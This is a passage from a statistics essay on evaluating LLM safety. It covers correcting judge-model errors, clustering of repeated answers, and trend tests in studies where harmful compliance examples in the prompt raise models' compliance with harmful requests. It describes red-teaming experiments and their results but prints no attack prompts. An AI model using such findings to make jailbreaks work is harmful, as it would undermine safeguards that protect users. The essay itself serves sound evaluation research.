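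The flip rate also depended on the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 32% with the Llama judge and 27.3% with Claude. Counting only answers on which the judges agreed lowered the flip rate for the two models together from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen rightly warns that this drop does not measure judge error, because judges are likely to disagree on answers that really are borderline.

Kappa doesn't show whether a rate is biased. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two judges had a similar kappa of 0.67 over 250 answers. They disagreed about 12 answers, seven in one direction and five in the other, so they labelled almost the same number as unsafe, 21 and 19. The disagreements don't cancel in Larsen's data, where 1,498 answers counted as compliance only when Claude judged them and 538 only when Llama did.

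### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If people label a sample of the answers, researchers can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them. The sensitivity q₁ is the share of real compliances that the judge catches, and the specificity q₀ is the share of harmless answers that it labels correctly. With a true rate θ, the judge will on average report

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

The first term is the real compliances that the judge catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

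θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

*SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, provides realistic error rates for a language-model judge. People and the judge labelled the same 500 answers. The judge identified 183 of 186 unsafe answers (98.4% sensitivity) but also flagged 43 of 314 safe ones (86.3% specificity). In all 43 cases, the model being tested had refused and then discussed the topic harmlessly.

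Suppose this judge finds compliance in 40 of 200 new answers, or 20%. The corrected rate is (0.200 + 0.863 − 1) / (0.863 + 0.984 − 1), or about 7.4%. Most of the apparent compliances would be false alarms, even though the judge is correct about 90% of the time. When compliance is rare, nearly all answers are harmless, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many errors.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the new answers and the judge's error rates. In this example it runs from 0% to 15.5%. The Wilson interval for the uncorrected 20% runs from 15.0% to 26.1%, so ignoring the judge's errors would give a narrower interval that barely overlaps the corrected one. Nearly all the uncertainty about the judge comes from its specificity, so when compliance is rare, human labellers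 should spend most of their time on harmless answers.

If the judge makes errors at the same rate in both conditions of a comparison, the measured difference is smaller than the true difference but has the same direction. It equals the true difference multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.85 for this judge. If the error rates differ, the judge can produce a measured difference where there is no true one. Suppose two models each comply with 10% of requests, and the judge correctly flags 98% of the compliant answers from both but wrongly flags 5% of one model's harmless answers and 14% of the other's. The measured compliance rates would be 14.3% and 22.4%. A model that explains its refusals at length could therefore look more dangerous than one that refuses in a sentence, if the judge wrongly flags long refusals more often.

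Applying one set of error rates to both models would slightly widen this false gap. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case with real data, where a shared correction on a set of biology questions indicated with apparent confidence that the more accurate model was the less accurate one. Researchers can avoid this by estimating the judge's error rates separately for each condition, but this takes many human labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the difference between two conditions using 48 calibration examples for each, and got an interval of −14.6 to +19.7 points.

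## Repeated answers to one scenario are not independent: a study with three runs each

Repeated answers to one prompt resemble one another, so each adds less information than an answer to a new prompt would. *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) reports enough detail to calculate how much less. The study tested five open models with 12 to 70 billion parameters on 20 harmful scenarios from each of seven domains. Each model answered every scenario three times at a temperature of 0.7. A judge, Gemma 3 27B, rated the harmful guidance in each answer from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as compliance.

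Each domain's rate therefore comes from 5 × 20 × 3 = 300 answers. Bugaud treats one model's three answers to one scenario as a cluster of related answers, which gives 100 model-scenario pairs per domain. The table compares the published intervals, which account for this clustering, with intervals from the usual formula for 300 independent answers.

| Domain | Compliance | 95% interval by pair | 95% interval by answer | Implied correlation |
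|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 10.0% to 20.0% | 10.7% to 18.7% | 0.28 |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 15.0% to 28.7% | 17.0% to 26.3% | 0.58 |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 17.7% to 32.0% | 19.8% to 29.5% | 0.57 |
| Elections | 25.0% | 18.3% to 32.0% | 20.1% to 29.9% | 0.48 |
| Labour | 49.7% | 41.0% to 58.3% | 44.0% to 55.3% | 0.67 |
| Science fraud | 69.7% | 61.7% to 77.3% | 64.5% to 74.9% | 0.62 |
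| Surveillance | 85.7% | 79.7% to 91.3% | 81.7% to 89.6% | 0.57 |

Bugaud reports that the intervals by pair are about 1.4 times wider. The last column shows how strongly answers within a pair must be correlated to produce the widening in each domain.

### What 300 answers are worth

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two answers from the same cluster. At 0, the answers in a cluster are no more alike than answers from different clusters. At 1, they always agree. If a single answer has variance σ², the average of m answers combines m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by m²:

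Var = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. Intervals widen by a factor of its square root. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would give the same precision.

A 1.4-fold widening means a design effect of 1.4², or 1.96. With three runs, 1 + 2ρ = 1.96, so ρ is 0.48. The effective sample size is 300/1.96, or about 153. One run per pair would have given 100 answers from different pairs, so the other 200 answers added about as much information as 53 new pairs. Across the seven domains, the effective sample size ranges from 128 for labour to 192 for trafficking.

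An analyst who treats all 300 observations as independent will also find too many significant differences. With a design effect of 1.96, a gap of 1.96 apparent standard errors is 1.4 true standard errors, and chance produces a gap that large 16% of the time instead of 5%. With ten runs per pair and the same correlation, the false-positive rate would rise to about 40%.

### The same 20 scenarios went to all five models

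The model-domain pairs are not independent either, although Bugaud calls the pair the natural independent unit. Each domain's 20 scenarios went to all five models, so a scenario that most models tend to accept raises the rate in several pairs at once. This kind of agreement is common. Anthropic found that leading models' question scores on popular tests had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7.

In Bugaud's breakdown of the variation among all 700 pairs, differences between scenarios within a domain account for 26% and differences between models for 15%. The breakdown also gives a rough estimate of how much wider the intervals should be. The sum of squares for scenarios is 206.2, which divided by its 133 degrees of freedom (19 for each domain) gives 1.55. If the pairs were independent, this figure would be about 0.72, the average squared deviation of a pair from its domain's mean. The variance is therefore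 about 2.1 times what the pair-based calculation assumes.

Intervals based on scenarios would then be about 1.5 times wider than the published ones and twice as wide as those that count every answer. The 300 answers in a domain would carry about as much information as 70 independent ones. These figures are approximate because the sums of squares are too large for yes-or-no labels and must refer to the 1-to-5 ratings.

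The main result holds after the correction, because compliance was 71 points higher for surveillance than for trafficking, far more than the extra uncertainty could explain. The 20-point gap between labour and science fraud is less certain. It equals 5.1 standard errors if answers are independent, 3.4 if pairs are, and about 2.3 if only scenarios are. With 20 scenarios per domain and rates in this range, the study would have 80% power only if the true gap were at least about 24 points.

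Bugaud also highlights a gap within the labour domain, where the models never complied with requests about exploiting migrants but complied with 84.4% of those about monitoring workers. That percentage matches 38 answers out of 45, which would come from three scenarios. Three scenarios are too few to show that the topic caused the gap, since their wording could also have caused it.

These calculations treat the five models as fixed. A claim about open models in general needs a sample of models, as with Cisco's suggestion about DeepSeek's training. Each of the five complied more often on surveillance than on trafficking, by 47 to 85 points. A t interval based on those five gaps runs from about 51 to 91 points, so this difference probably extends to similar models. (A t interval replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier to allow for a standard error estimated from few observations.)

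### A significant difference that disappears

Suppose a researcher puts 20 scenarios to one model under two framings, with three runs each, and gets these invented results.

| Number of scenarios | Compliances in 3 runs, first framing | Compliances in 3 runs, second framing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |

Under the first framing, 12 of 60 answers (20%) are compliant, compared with 24 of 60 (40%) under the second. Fisher's exact test on the answers gives a p-value of 0.028, so the second framing appears to double harmful compliance.

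But only eight scenarios changed, six towards compliance and two away from it. If the framing made no difference, each scenario's change would be equally likely to go in either direction. Keeping or reversing each of the eight changes gives 256 possible outcomes, and 30 of them have a total change at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is therefore 30/256, or 0.12.

With 30 runs per scenario in the same proportions, a test on the answers would give a p-value below one in a trillion. The test on scenarios would still give 0.12, because the extra runs would provide no information about other scenarios. They would strengthen only claims about the 20 scenarios tested.

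### From scenario averages to hierarchical models

Averaging the runs for each scenario is the simplest remedy. In the example, the researcher would:

1. calculate the share of compliances for each scenario under each framing;
2. subtract the first share from the second, which gives 20 differences;
3. divide the standard deviation of those differences by √20 to get the standard error, here 11.4 points;
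4. multiply it by 2.09, the t value for 20 scenarios, to get the margin on either side of the average.

The interval for the 20-point difference is −4 to 44 points, and the p-value is 0.10. Miller also recommends averaging the repeated answers to each scenario, and warns that a standard error pooled across all the answers is wrong because answers to the same scenario are not independent. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, averages repeated answers too. If several models answer the same scenarios and the claim is about their overall rate, each scenario's average should include the answers from all the models.

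The cluster bootstrap also keeps each scenario's answers together. The researcher draws 20 scenarios at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each draw includes all of that scenario's answers under both framings. The researcher then recalculates the difference, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval, which runs from roughly −2 to 42 points in the example. Bugaud used 10,000 repetitions but resampled model-scenario pairs, so the five models' answers to the same scenario could be drawn separately. Resampling the 20 scenarios, with all five models' answers attached, would have preserved the connection between those answers.

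Clustered standard errors get nearly the same result from a formula. For a single rate, let s be the score of one answer, s̄ the average of all n scores, and c a cluster. Apart from a negligible adjustment, Miller's formula amounts to

SE = (1/n) × √(Σ_c [Σ_(i in c) (s_i,c − s̄)]²).

The inner sum adds up the deviations within a cluster, and the total is then squared. When the answers agree, their deviations add up and the standard error grows, whereas the deviations of unrelated answers tend to cancel. For a paired comparison, the scores are replaced by the differences between the two conditions. In the example, this gives a standard error of 11.2 points and an interval of −2 to 42 points.

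The correction can be large in ordinary benchmarks as well. Miller found that accounting for clustering multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages, but only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.

Mixed-effects logistic regression models the answers directly and can handle several sources of resemblance at once. For scenario i and model j, with x equal to 0 for the first framing and 1 for the second, it might take the form

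log[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + (β₁ + wᵢ)x + uᵢ + vⱼ.

Here uᵢ lets compliance differ between scenarios, vⱼ lets it differ between models, and wᵢ lets the effect of the framing differ between scenarios. The software estimates how much each term varies, along with the average effect β₁.

Leaving out wᵢ is a serious mistake if the claim concerns other scenarios, because it means assuming that the framing affects every scenario equally. The Mantel-Haenszel test allows for different baselines but tests for one common effect. In the invented example, it gives a p-value of about 0.001, even smaller than the 0.028 from treating all the answers as independent. However, small experiments often have too little data to estimate the variation in wᵢ, and Arawjo (2026) notes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that mixed models are hard to fit to such data.

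Hierarchical Bayesian models have a similar structure but add priors, which keep the estimates stable when data are scarce. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, presents a version for AI tests. For repeated scenarios, a simple model of this kind gives each scenario i its own compliance rate pᵢ and assumes that the log-odds of these rates follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. It estimates the rates, μ and τ jointly.

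This leads to partial pooling, which moves each scenario's estimate towards the overall average, especially if the scenario has few runs. The arithmetic is easy in a related model that describes the scenario rates with a beta distribution. With an overall rate of 20% and an intra-cluster correlation of 0.5, a scenario with 3 compliances in 3 runs gets an estimate of (3 + 0.2)/(3 + 1), or 80%, and a scenario with no compliances in 3 runs gets 5%.

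Luettgau and colleagues tested four AI models on GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, with ten repeats per task. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary of *HiBayES*, the method could handle tasks that agents always or never solved. A beta-binomial statistical model, which allows for extra variation between results, fitted the data better than an ordinary binomial one. Fitting these statistical models takes more work than averaging, because the software draws thousands of samples from the posterior and the analyst must check that separate sequences of samples agree.

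The priors also need care. Luettgau and colleagues analysed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Their prior made it unlikely that the standard deviation between the two domains exceeded 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but the estimated success rates were 47% and 84%, which are 1.8 apart on that scale. Thousands of answers outweighed the prior, but 20 scenarios might not. A researcher who used the same prior in a small safety test would be assuming that scenarios hardly differ, which is close to treating repeated answers to one scenario as independent.

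The study's rule for declaring two models equivalent is also unreliable in small samples. It counts them as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A model with very few answers has a wide interval, so it could pass as equivalent for lack of data.

### How few scenarios are too few

Bowyer and colleagues also ran their simulation with clustered questions, again using data sets of 3 to 100 questions. Each cluster's rate varied around the overall rate, and they drew the amount of variation between clusters at random. The distribution they drew from implies an average intra-cluster correlation of about 0.6, close to the figure in Bugaud's study.

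Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters achieved the stated coverage at every sample size. Methods that ignored the clusters fell short, as did clustered standard errors and a clustered bootstrap when data were scarce. The Bayesian model had an advantage because its assumptions matched the process that generated the data. It still did well when Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of the overall rate, but those reruns did not test the effect of a wrong assumption about how much clusters differ. The simulations did not include mixed-effects regression.

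They also give no minimum number of clusters, because their sample sizes count questions. The threshold of 20 to 30 that Luettgau and colleagues mention is for data points per group in a t-test. A separate calculation suggests a similar range is reasonable for clusters. It assumes the most favourable case, in which the cluster averages follow a normal distribution and all clusters are the same size. A 95% interval made from the clustered standard error and the usual 1.96 then has these coverages:

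| Clusters | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 30 | 94% |

The cluster bootstrap has a similar weakness, because it also estimates the variation from the few clusters in the sample. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items, and his software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15. Mixed-effects regression also becomes unreliable with few scenarios, because it has to estimate the spread of scenario effects from them.

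Averaging per scenario and using a t multiplier is a sensible default for about 20 scenarios with rates well away from 0% and 100%, where it corrects the coverage. With fewer scenarios, or rates near either end, a hierarchical Bayesian model is better, provided the researcher checks whether a different prior changes the conclusion. No method makes a very small sample precise. When Bowyer and colleagues tried t intervals for the difference between two models on unclustered data, coverage improved, but the intervals at the smallest sample sizes were more than 100 percentage points wide.

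Bugaud's later test covered five closed models through GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Software filters blocked many of the requests to GPT-5.2. That model's compliance rate for environmental crime was 18.5%, with a bootstrap interval of 0% to 44.4%. These figures match 5 compliances in 27 answers from nine scenarios. The interval wrongly includes 0%, which cannot be the true rate because the model did comply.

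When the count is zero, the bootstrap and clustered standard errors again give an interval of zero width. In the main study, Llama 3.3 complied in none of its 60 answers to the environmental scenarios. If the answers were independent, the upper bound on its true compliance rate would be 4.9%. If the three runs of each scenario always agreed, there would in effect be only 20 answers, and the bound would be 13.9%. The higher figure is the cautious choice when the correlation between runs is unknown.

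## Reading a trend across ordered conditions: compliance as harmful examples are added

The domains in Bugaud's study have no natural order. Many other safety experiments vary something by degrees, such as conversation length or the number of examples in a prompt, and researchers want to know whether compliance rises along the scale. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) ran such an experiment on four open models. Each prompt began with examples of an assistant complying with harmless or harmful requests and ended with a new harmful request. The harmful share of the examples was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They repeated the experiment with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 examples per prompt.

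At every level, each model answered the same 1,404 harmful requests twice, with a new random choice of examples each time. A judge model labelled each model's 2,808 answers per level as compliance or refusal. With no examples, the compliance rate was 33.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, 22.4% for Gemma 4 31B, 15.7% for OLMo 3.1 32B and 10.3% for GPT-OSS-20B.

Compliance generally rose with the share of harmful examples in every model except GPT-OSS. With 64 examples, Llama's rate was 23.3% when a quarter of them were harmful, 40.8% at a half and 50.8% at three quarters. Its rate with no examples was 33.8%, higher than at a quarter, so a rise across the five levels doesn't mean that adding examples always makes a model more compliant. The paper reports in one place that Gemma's rate rose from 51.1% at a quarter to 68.3% at three quarters, but its figures elsewhere imply a range of 56.0% to 64.3%.

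### The model whose curve looks flat

For each model and each total number of examples, Dai and Patel used Pearson's chi-squared test to check whether the five rates could be equal. With nⱼ answers and an observed rate p̂ⱼ at level j, and p̂ as the overall rate, the statistic is

χ² = Σ nⱼ(p̂ⱼ − p̂)² / [p̂(1 − p̂)].

χ² is the sum of the squared distances of the rates from their average, divided by the variance that chance would produce. If all the true rates are equal, χ² averages about the number of degrees of freedom, which is one less than the number of levels. Here there are four degrees of freedom.

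For Llama, OLMo and Gemma, the test rejected equality every time, with p-values from 0.00015 down to about 10⁻²³⁵. Dai and Patel describe GPT-OSS's compliance as relatively stable, but the test rejected equality for most totals there too. The table shows the p-values for GPT-OSS and the χ² values they imply. The last column shows how far apart the lowest and highest compliance rates would have to be to produce each χ², if the rates average 10% and change by equal steps.

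| Examples in the prompt | p-value | Implied χ² | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.41 | 4 | 1.4 points |
| 8 | 0.00054 | 20 | 3.2 points |
| 16 | 0.035 | 10 | 2.3 points |
| 32 | 0.00087 | 19 | 3.1 points |
| 64 | 0.0000063 | 29 | 3.9 points |
| 128 | 7 × 10⁻³⁴ | 162 | 9.1 points |

Five identical conditions of this size would differ by an average of about 1.3 points from lowest to highest, so a gap of 3 points is probably real even though it is hard to see on a chart. With 20 answers per level, the same rates as in the 32-example row would give a χ² of about 0.13, which is far from significant. *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research* reports simulated studies of 100 to 9,000 observations in which the true effect was equally small, but the p-values fell steadily as the studies grew. A p-value of 0.00087 therefore doesn't make a 3-point gap important.

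Dai and Patel lowered their significance threshold to 0.0083 because they ran six tests per model. For GPT-OSS, they list only the results for 32, 64 and 128 examples as significant in their text, but the result for 8 examples also falls below the threshold.

Dai and Patel conclude that all four models distinguish harmful examples from harmless ones, but this explanation is less certain for GPT-OSS. In the main experiment, the harmless examples came from general conversations. When they replaced these with harmless rewrites of harmful requests, which resemble the originals in style and length, no result for GPT-OSS passed the threshold. With 128 examples, the p-value rose from 7 × 10⁻³⁴ to 0.23. GPT-OSS may therefore have been reacting to the style or length of the examples rather than to whether they were harmful. The other three models still showed clear differences with the rewrites.

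### Any difference, or a trend?

The chi-squared test gives the same answer if someone shuffles the levels, because the formula contains nothing about their order. A small p-value could come from a steady rise, a steady fall or a single unusual level. A trend test gives each level a score, usually 0, 1, 2 and so on, and measures whether compliance goes up or down with the score. William Cochran and Peter Armitage developed the standard version for yes-or-no data in the 1950s. If level j has score xⱼ and Yⱼ compliances, and x̄ is the average score, then

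z = Σ(xⱼ − x̄)Yⱼ / √[p̂(1 − p̂) Σnⱼ(xⱼ − x̄)²].

The numerator is positive when compliances concentrate at the higher levels and negative when they concentrate at the lower ones. The denominator is the numerator's standard deviation if the true compliance rate is the same at every level. The ratio is a z statistic, so values above 1.96 or below −1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

In an invented experiment with 20 fresh prompts at each of four levels, the model complies 2, 3, 4 and 5 times, so the rate rises steadily from 10% to 25%. The scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, minus their average, are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the numerator is −3 − 1.5 + 2 + 7.5 = 5. The overall rate is 14 in 80, or 17.5%, so the denominator is √(0.175 × 0.825 × 100), or about 3.8. This gives a z of about 1.3 and a p-value of about 0.19. An exact version of the test, based on every way of distributing the 14 compliances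 among the 80 answers, gives a p-value of 0.24.

The ordinary chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.63 for the same counts. Its χ² equals the trend test's z², 1.73, because the rates lie on a straight line and the trend accounts for all the variation between them. The p-values differ because chance alone produces an average χ² of 3 with the chi-squared test's three degrees of freedom, but an average z² of only 1 with the trend test's single degree of freedom.

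The University of Vermont's *treatment of ordinal variables in a contingency table* gives an example with five ordered groups, like Dai and Patel's study. It uses slightly altered data from a real study of 126 patients with eating disorders, and compares treatment dropout by the number of traumatic events patients had experienced in childhood. The chi-squared test gives 9.46 with four degrees of freedom (p = 0.051). The trend accounts for 5.76 of this, with one degree of freedom (p = 0.016). The remaining 3.70, with three degrees of freedom, is well within what chance would produce (p = 0.30).

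The dropout rates in that example were 45%, 38%, 60%, 83% and 67%, so a trend can be significant even when some steps go down. Brownstein and Cai make the same point about popular trend tests in *Tests of trend between disease outcomes and ordinal covariates* (2019), and add that the Cochran-Armitage test can produce too many false positives when the groups differ greatly in size.

Trend tests can also miss large differences. If a model complied 2, 8, 8 and 2 times in 20, the chi-squared test would give a p-value of 0.022, but the trend statistic would be zero. The statistician Martin Bland gives a similar example, an infection that is more common among younger and older men than among those in between. A safety researcher who expects compliance to rise and then fall, perhaps because very long prompts confuse the model, should not rely on a trend test alone.

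### The same test as a regression

Logistic regression describes a trend with the equation

log[p/(1 − p)] = α + βx,

where p is the compliance rate at score x. The left side is the log-odds of compliance, and β is the amount by which it changes per level. A test of whether β is zero is a trend test. According to lecture notes from the University of Maryland's *Variant GLM models and I × 2 and 2×2×K Tables*, one standard form of it, the score test, is equivalent to the Cochran-Armitage test. In the invented example, β is about 0.36, so the odds of compliance rise by about 43% per level. The 95% interval runs from a 17% fall to a rise of about 145%.

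The regression has two advantages over the simple test: it estimates the size of the trend, and it can include other variables. Dai and Patel needed this because raising the harmful share at a fixed total removes a harmless example for every harmful one it adds. In a second experiment they varied the two numbers separately and fitted

log[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ log(harmful + 1) + β₂ log(harmless + 1).

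For Llama, β₂ was −0.178, so harmless examples reduced compliance with the final request. Adding 64 of them would lower a 40% rate to about 24%. For GPT-OSS, β₂ was +0.032 (p = 0.011), so adding 64 would raise a 10% rate to about 11.3%. Dai and Patel rightly call that effect small.

The logarithms in this equation are one choice of scores, under which going from 3 examples to 7 counts as much as going from 63 to 127. Armitage pointed out that the choice affects his test's power but not its validity, as *Armitage's trend test for genome-wide association analysis* explains. If the four levels in the invented example were 0, 4, 16 and 64 harmful examples, using those numbers as scores would give a p-value of 0.24 instead of 0.19. The researcher has to choose the scores before seeing the results. One alternative, from *A modified Armitage test* (2020), is to fit three regressions, on the raw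 dose, its rank and its logarithm, and base a single test on the strongest result, with a correction for having tried three.

### When the same prompts recur at every level

The Cochran-Armitage test assumes that all the answers are independent, but most experiments reuse the same prompts at every level. As with two conditions, the reader needs to know which prompts the model complied with, not just how many. Suppose the invented experiment had used the same 20 prompts throughout. At one extreme, the model complies with two prompts at all four levels, starts complying with one more at each new level, and never goes back to refusing a prompt. At the other extreme, all 14 compliances come from different prompts. An exact test can account for the reuse by shuffling each prompt's four outcomes (comply or refuse) among the levels and counting how often the trend is at least as strong as the one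 observed.

| How the 14 compliances arise | Exact p-value for trend |
|---|---|
| Fresh prompts at each level | 0.24 |
| Same prompts, no prompt goes back to refusal | 0.021 |
| Same prompts, each complies only once | 0.28 |

All three rows have the same published rates. In the second row, 17 of the 20 prompts never change, and the other three change in the order that a real trend would produce. Only one of the 96 equally likely ways to arrange the labels of those three prompts gives a rise this strong. A fall of the same strength also counts, so the p-value is 2/96.

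To test for any difference instead of a trend, researchers can use Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two conditions. With k levels, Cⱼ compliances at level j and Rᵢ compliances for prompt i,

Q = k(k − 1) Σ(Cⱼ − C̄)² / ΣRᵢ(k − Rᵢ),

where C̄ is the average count per level. Prompts that always comply or always refuse add nothing to the denominator. In the second row, Q is 6.0 with three degrees of freedom, and the p-value is 0.11.

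The p-value of 0.021 applies only to the prompts in the experiment. For a claim about other prompts, the researcher can calculate a slope for each prompt and run a t-test on the 20 slopes, which gives a p-value of 0.09. Only three prompts changed, and a different set of 20 might have contained none like them.

Dai and Patel's tests treat all answers as independent, although the same requests recur at every level. This probably makes their chi-squared results too cautious as claims about those 1,404 requests, because the formula counts differences between easy and hard requests as noise. If those differences accounted for half the variance, the correct χ² would be about twice as large, and the result for GPT-OSS with 16 examples would pass the threshold too. This assumes that each request had its own random examples, as the description suggests. If all requests shared the same examples, each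 level would have only two sets, and an unusual set could shift that level's whole compliance rate.

### How often chance produces a perfect order

Four compliance rates that rise at every step can occur by chance, though they look convincing on a chart even when the test is not significant. If the number of harmful examples has no effect on compliance, every order of the rates is equally likely. Ignoring ties, the rates at k levels have k! possible orders, two of which are perfect (one rising, one falling), so the chance of a perfect order in either direction is 2/k!.

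| Levels | Chance of a perfect order |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 3 |
| 4 | 1 in 12 |
| 5 | 1 in 60 |

These chances are the same whether the prompts are fresh or reused. With only three levels, compliance will rise or fall steadily in a third of experiments even if adding examples has no effect, so a steady trend is weak evidence of one.

Small experiments often produce ties. With 20 fresh prompts at each of four levels and a true compliance rate of 20% throughout, all four counts differ in only about a third of experiments, and they strictly rise or strictly fall in about 3%. But most readers would also accept 2, 3, 3 and 5 as a steady rise. If ties are allowed, the chance of a rise or fall without any reversal is 18%.

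The order of the rates also doesn't show how far apart they are. Counts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are in the same order as 2, 7, 12 and 17, but the second set is much stronger evidence of a trend. A steep rise can be detected with few observations. The MRC CBU's *Linear trend test on proportions* gives an example in which people remember 3, 6 and 10 items out of 12 at three successive times, and the p-value for the trend is about 0.005.

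For the shallower rise in the invented example, z grows with the square root of the number of prompts if the four rates stay the same. Those rates would reach p = 0.05 with about 45 fresh prompts per level, and 80% power would take about 91. With 20 prompts per level, power is about 26%.

If the aim is only to detect the rise, the middle levels are inefficient. Four levels with 91 prompts each require 364 answers, while comparing only the lowest and highest levels would require about 200 for the same power. The middle levels are useful when the shape of the curve matters, for instance if a developer needs to know how many examples it takes before compliance starts to rise.

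### "Approaching significance"

Researchers often describe a p-value slightly above 0.05 as a trend towards significance. StatsChat's *Verging on a borderline trend* (2014) reproduces part of Matthew Hankins's collection of such phrases, including "a clear, strong trend (p=0.09)". *The trends for the “trend toward significance” in the pediatric literature* cites earlier counts that found this misuse in 3.4% of articles in anaesthesia journals and 8.7% of those in major oncology journals.

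The phrase suggests that more data would have made the result significant. In *Trap of trends to statistical significance*, Wood, Freemantle and colleagues (2014) calculated how extra data would change such p-values. Scientifically Sound's *implying theres a trend to statistical significance is not trendy* (2017) summarises their finding that the p-values are quite likely to become less significant. In the invented example, if every possible slope was equally plausible beforehand, doubling the number of prompts would increase the p-value 29% of the time and bring it below 0.05 only 46% of the time.

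*Common misinterpretations of statistical significance and P-values in dairy research* points out that a trend requires several results pointing the same way, so a single p-value cannot show one. It adds that nobody describes a p-value of 0.04 as tending towards non-significance. The word "trend" is especially confusing in an experiment with ordered levels, because "a trend (p = 0.09)" could mean either a measured slope or a result that narrowly missed significance. Authors can avoid this confusion by using "trend" only for the slope.

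After a near miss, researchers are also tempted to collect more data and test again. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* shows by simulation how false positives accumulate when someone retests after each new participant. A single extension produces fewer of them. If a researcher doubles the sample only when the first p-value is between 0.05 and 0.20, then tests all the data at the usual threshold, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 6.8%. Reinagel (2023), in *Is N-Hacking Ever OK?*, objects that the usual arguments against this practice assume unlimited extra samples, or extensions of experiments that were far from significance. The extension can be legitimate if the researcher plans it in advance and uses a stricter threshold. For example, testing once at 20 prompts and again at 40, with a threshold of 0.029 each time, keeps the overall false-positive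 rate at 5%.

### Choosing the levels afterwards

The 1-in-12 chance for four levels applies only if the researcher tested four levels and reported all of them. Suppose a researcher instead tests six levels, none of which has any effect, and looks for four whose results rise or fall steadily. Of the 720 possible orders of the six results, 414 contain such a set, so the chance of finding one is 57.5%.

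Few researchers would delete levels so blatantly, but other choices have a similar effect. A researcher may stop at the level where compliance peaks, merge two neighbouring levels to remove a dip, or switch from raw numbers to logarithms because the line looks straighter. For the last two cases, *Correction of the significance level when attempting multiple transformations* gives a way to adjust the p-value for the number of codings tried. It is simpler to fix the levels, scores and direction before the experiment and publish the count at every level tested. Dai and Patel report a test for every total number of examples, including the totals where GPT-OSS showed no significant difference.

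### One slope is significant and the other is not

Suppose a second model in the invented experiment complies 2, 4, 6 and 8 times. Its trend is significant (p = 0.021), while the first model's is not (p = 0.19). This doesn't show that harmful examples affect only the second model. Gelman and Stern (2006) explain in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* that even large changes in significance can come from small, non-significant differences in the underlying results.

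The right test compares the two slopes directly. The first model's compliance rises by 5 percentage points per level, with a standard error of 3.7, and the second model's rises by 10, with a standard error of 4.1. The difference is 5 points and its standard error is √(3.7² + 4.1²), or 5.5, so the p-value is 0.37. To run this test as a regression, the researcher would fit one regression to the data from both models and include an interaction term, which measures how much the two slopes differ.

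One of Dai and Patel's conclusions relies on a comparison of this kind. They tested OLMo at successive stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from sample answers, harmless examples increased compliance with harmful requests (β₂ = +0.092, p ≈ 10⁻³⁹). After preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the effect was no longer significant (β₂ = −0.011, p = 0.13). The two p-values alone don't show that the effect changed. But the coefficients differ by 0.103, which is about ten times the standard error of the difference implied by the p-values (about 0.010). The conclusion therefore holds for OLMo, although results from one model can't establish what preference optimisation does in general.

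### What a weak rise is worth

Some statisticians think the opposite mistake, dismissing every result above 0.05, is just as bad. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (McShane, Gal and colleagues, 2017) proposes dropping the threshold, treating the p-value as continuous, and weighing it alongside the plausibility of the mechanism, earlier findings and the quality of the data. On this view, compliance counts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are weak evidence of a rise, and a safety team would be wrong to ignore them.

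The observed z is e^(z²/2), or 2.4, times as probable under the best-fitting slope as under no slope. If the two were considered equally likely beforehand, the probability of the best-fitting slope is now 70%. This figure is generous, because any other slope would give a lower ratio.

Dai and Patel cite earlier research in which attacks became predictably more effective as the number of harmful examples grew into the hundreds, so a modest rise in a similar experiment is more credible than a rise with a new and arbitrary framing. A researcher who had committed to a one-sided test before seeing the results could also halve the p-value to 0.09.

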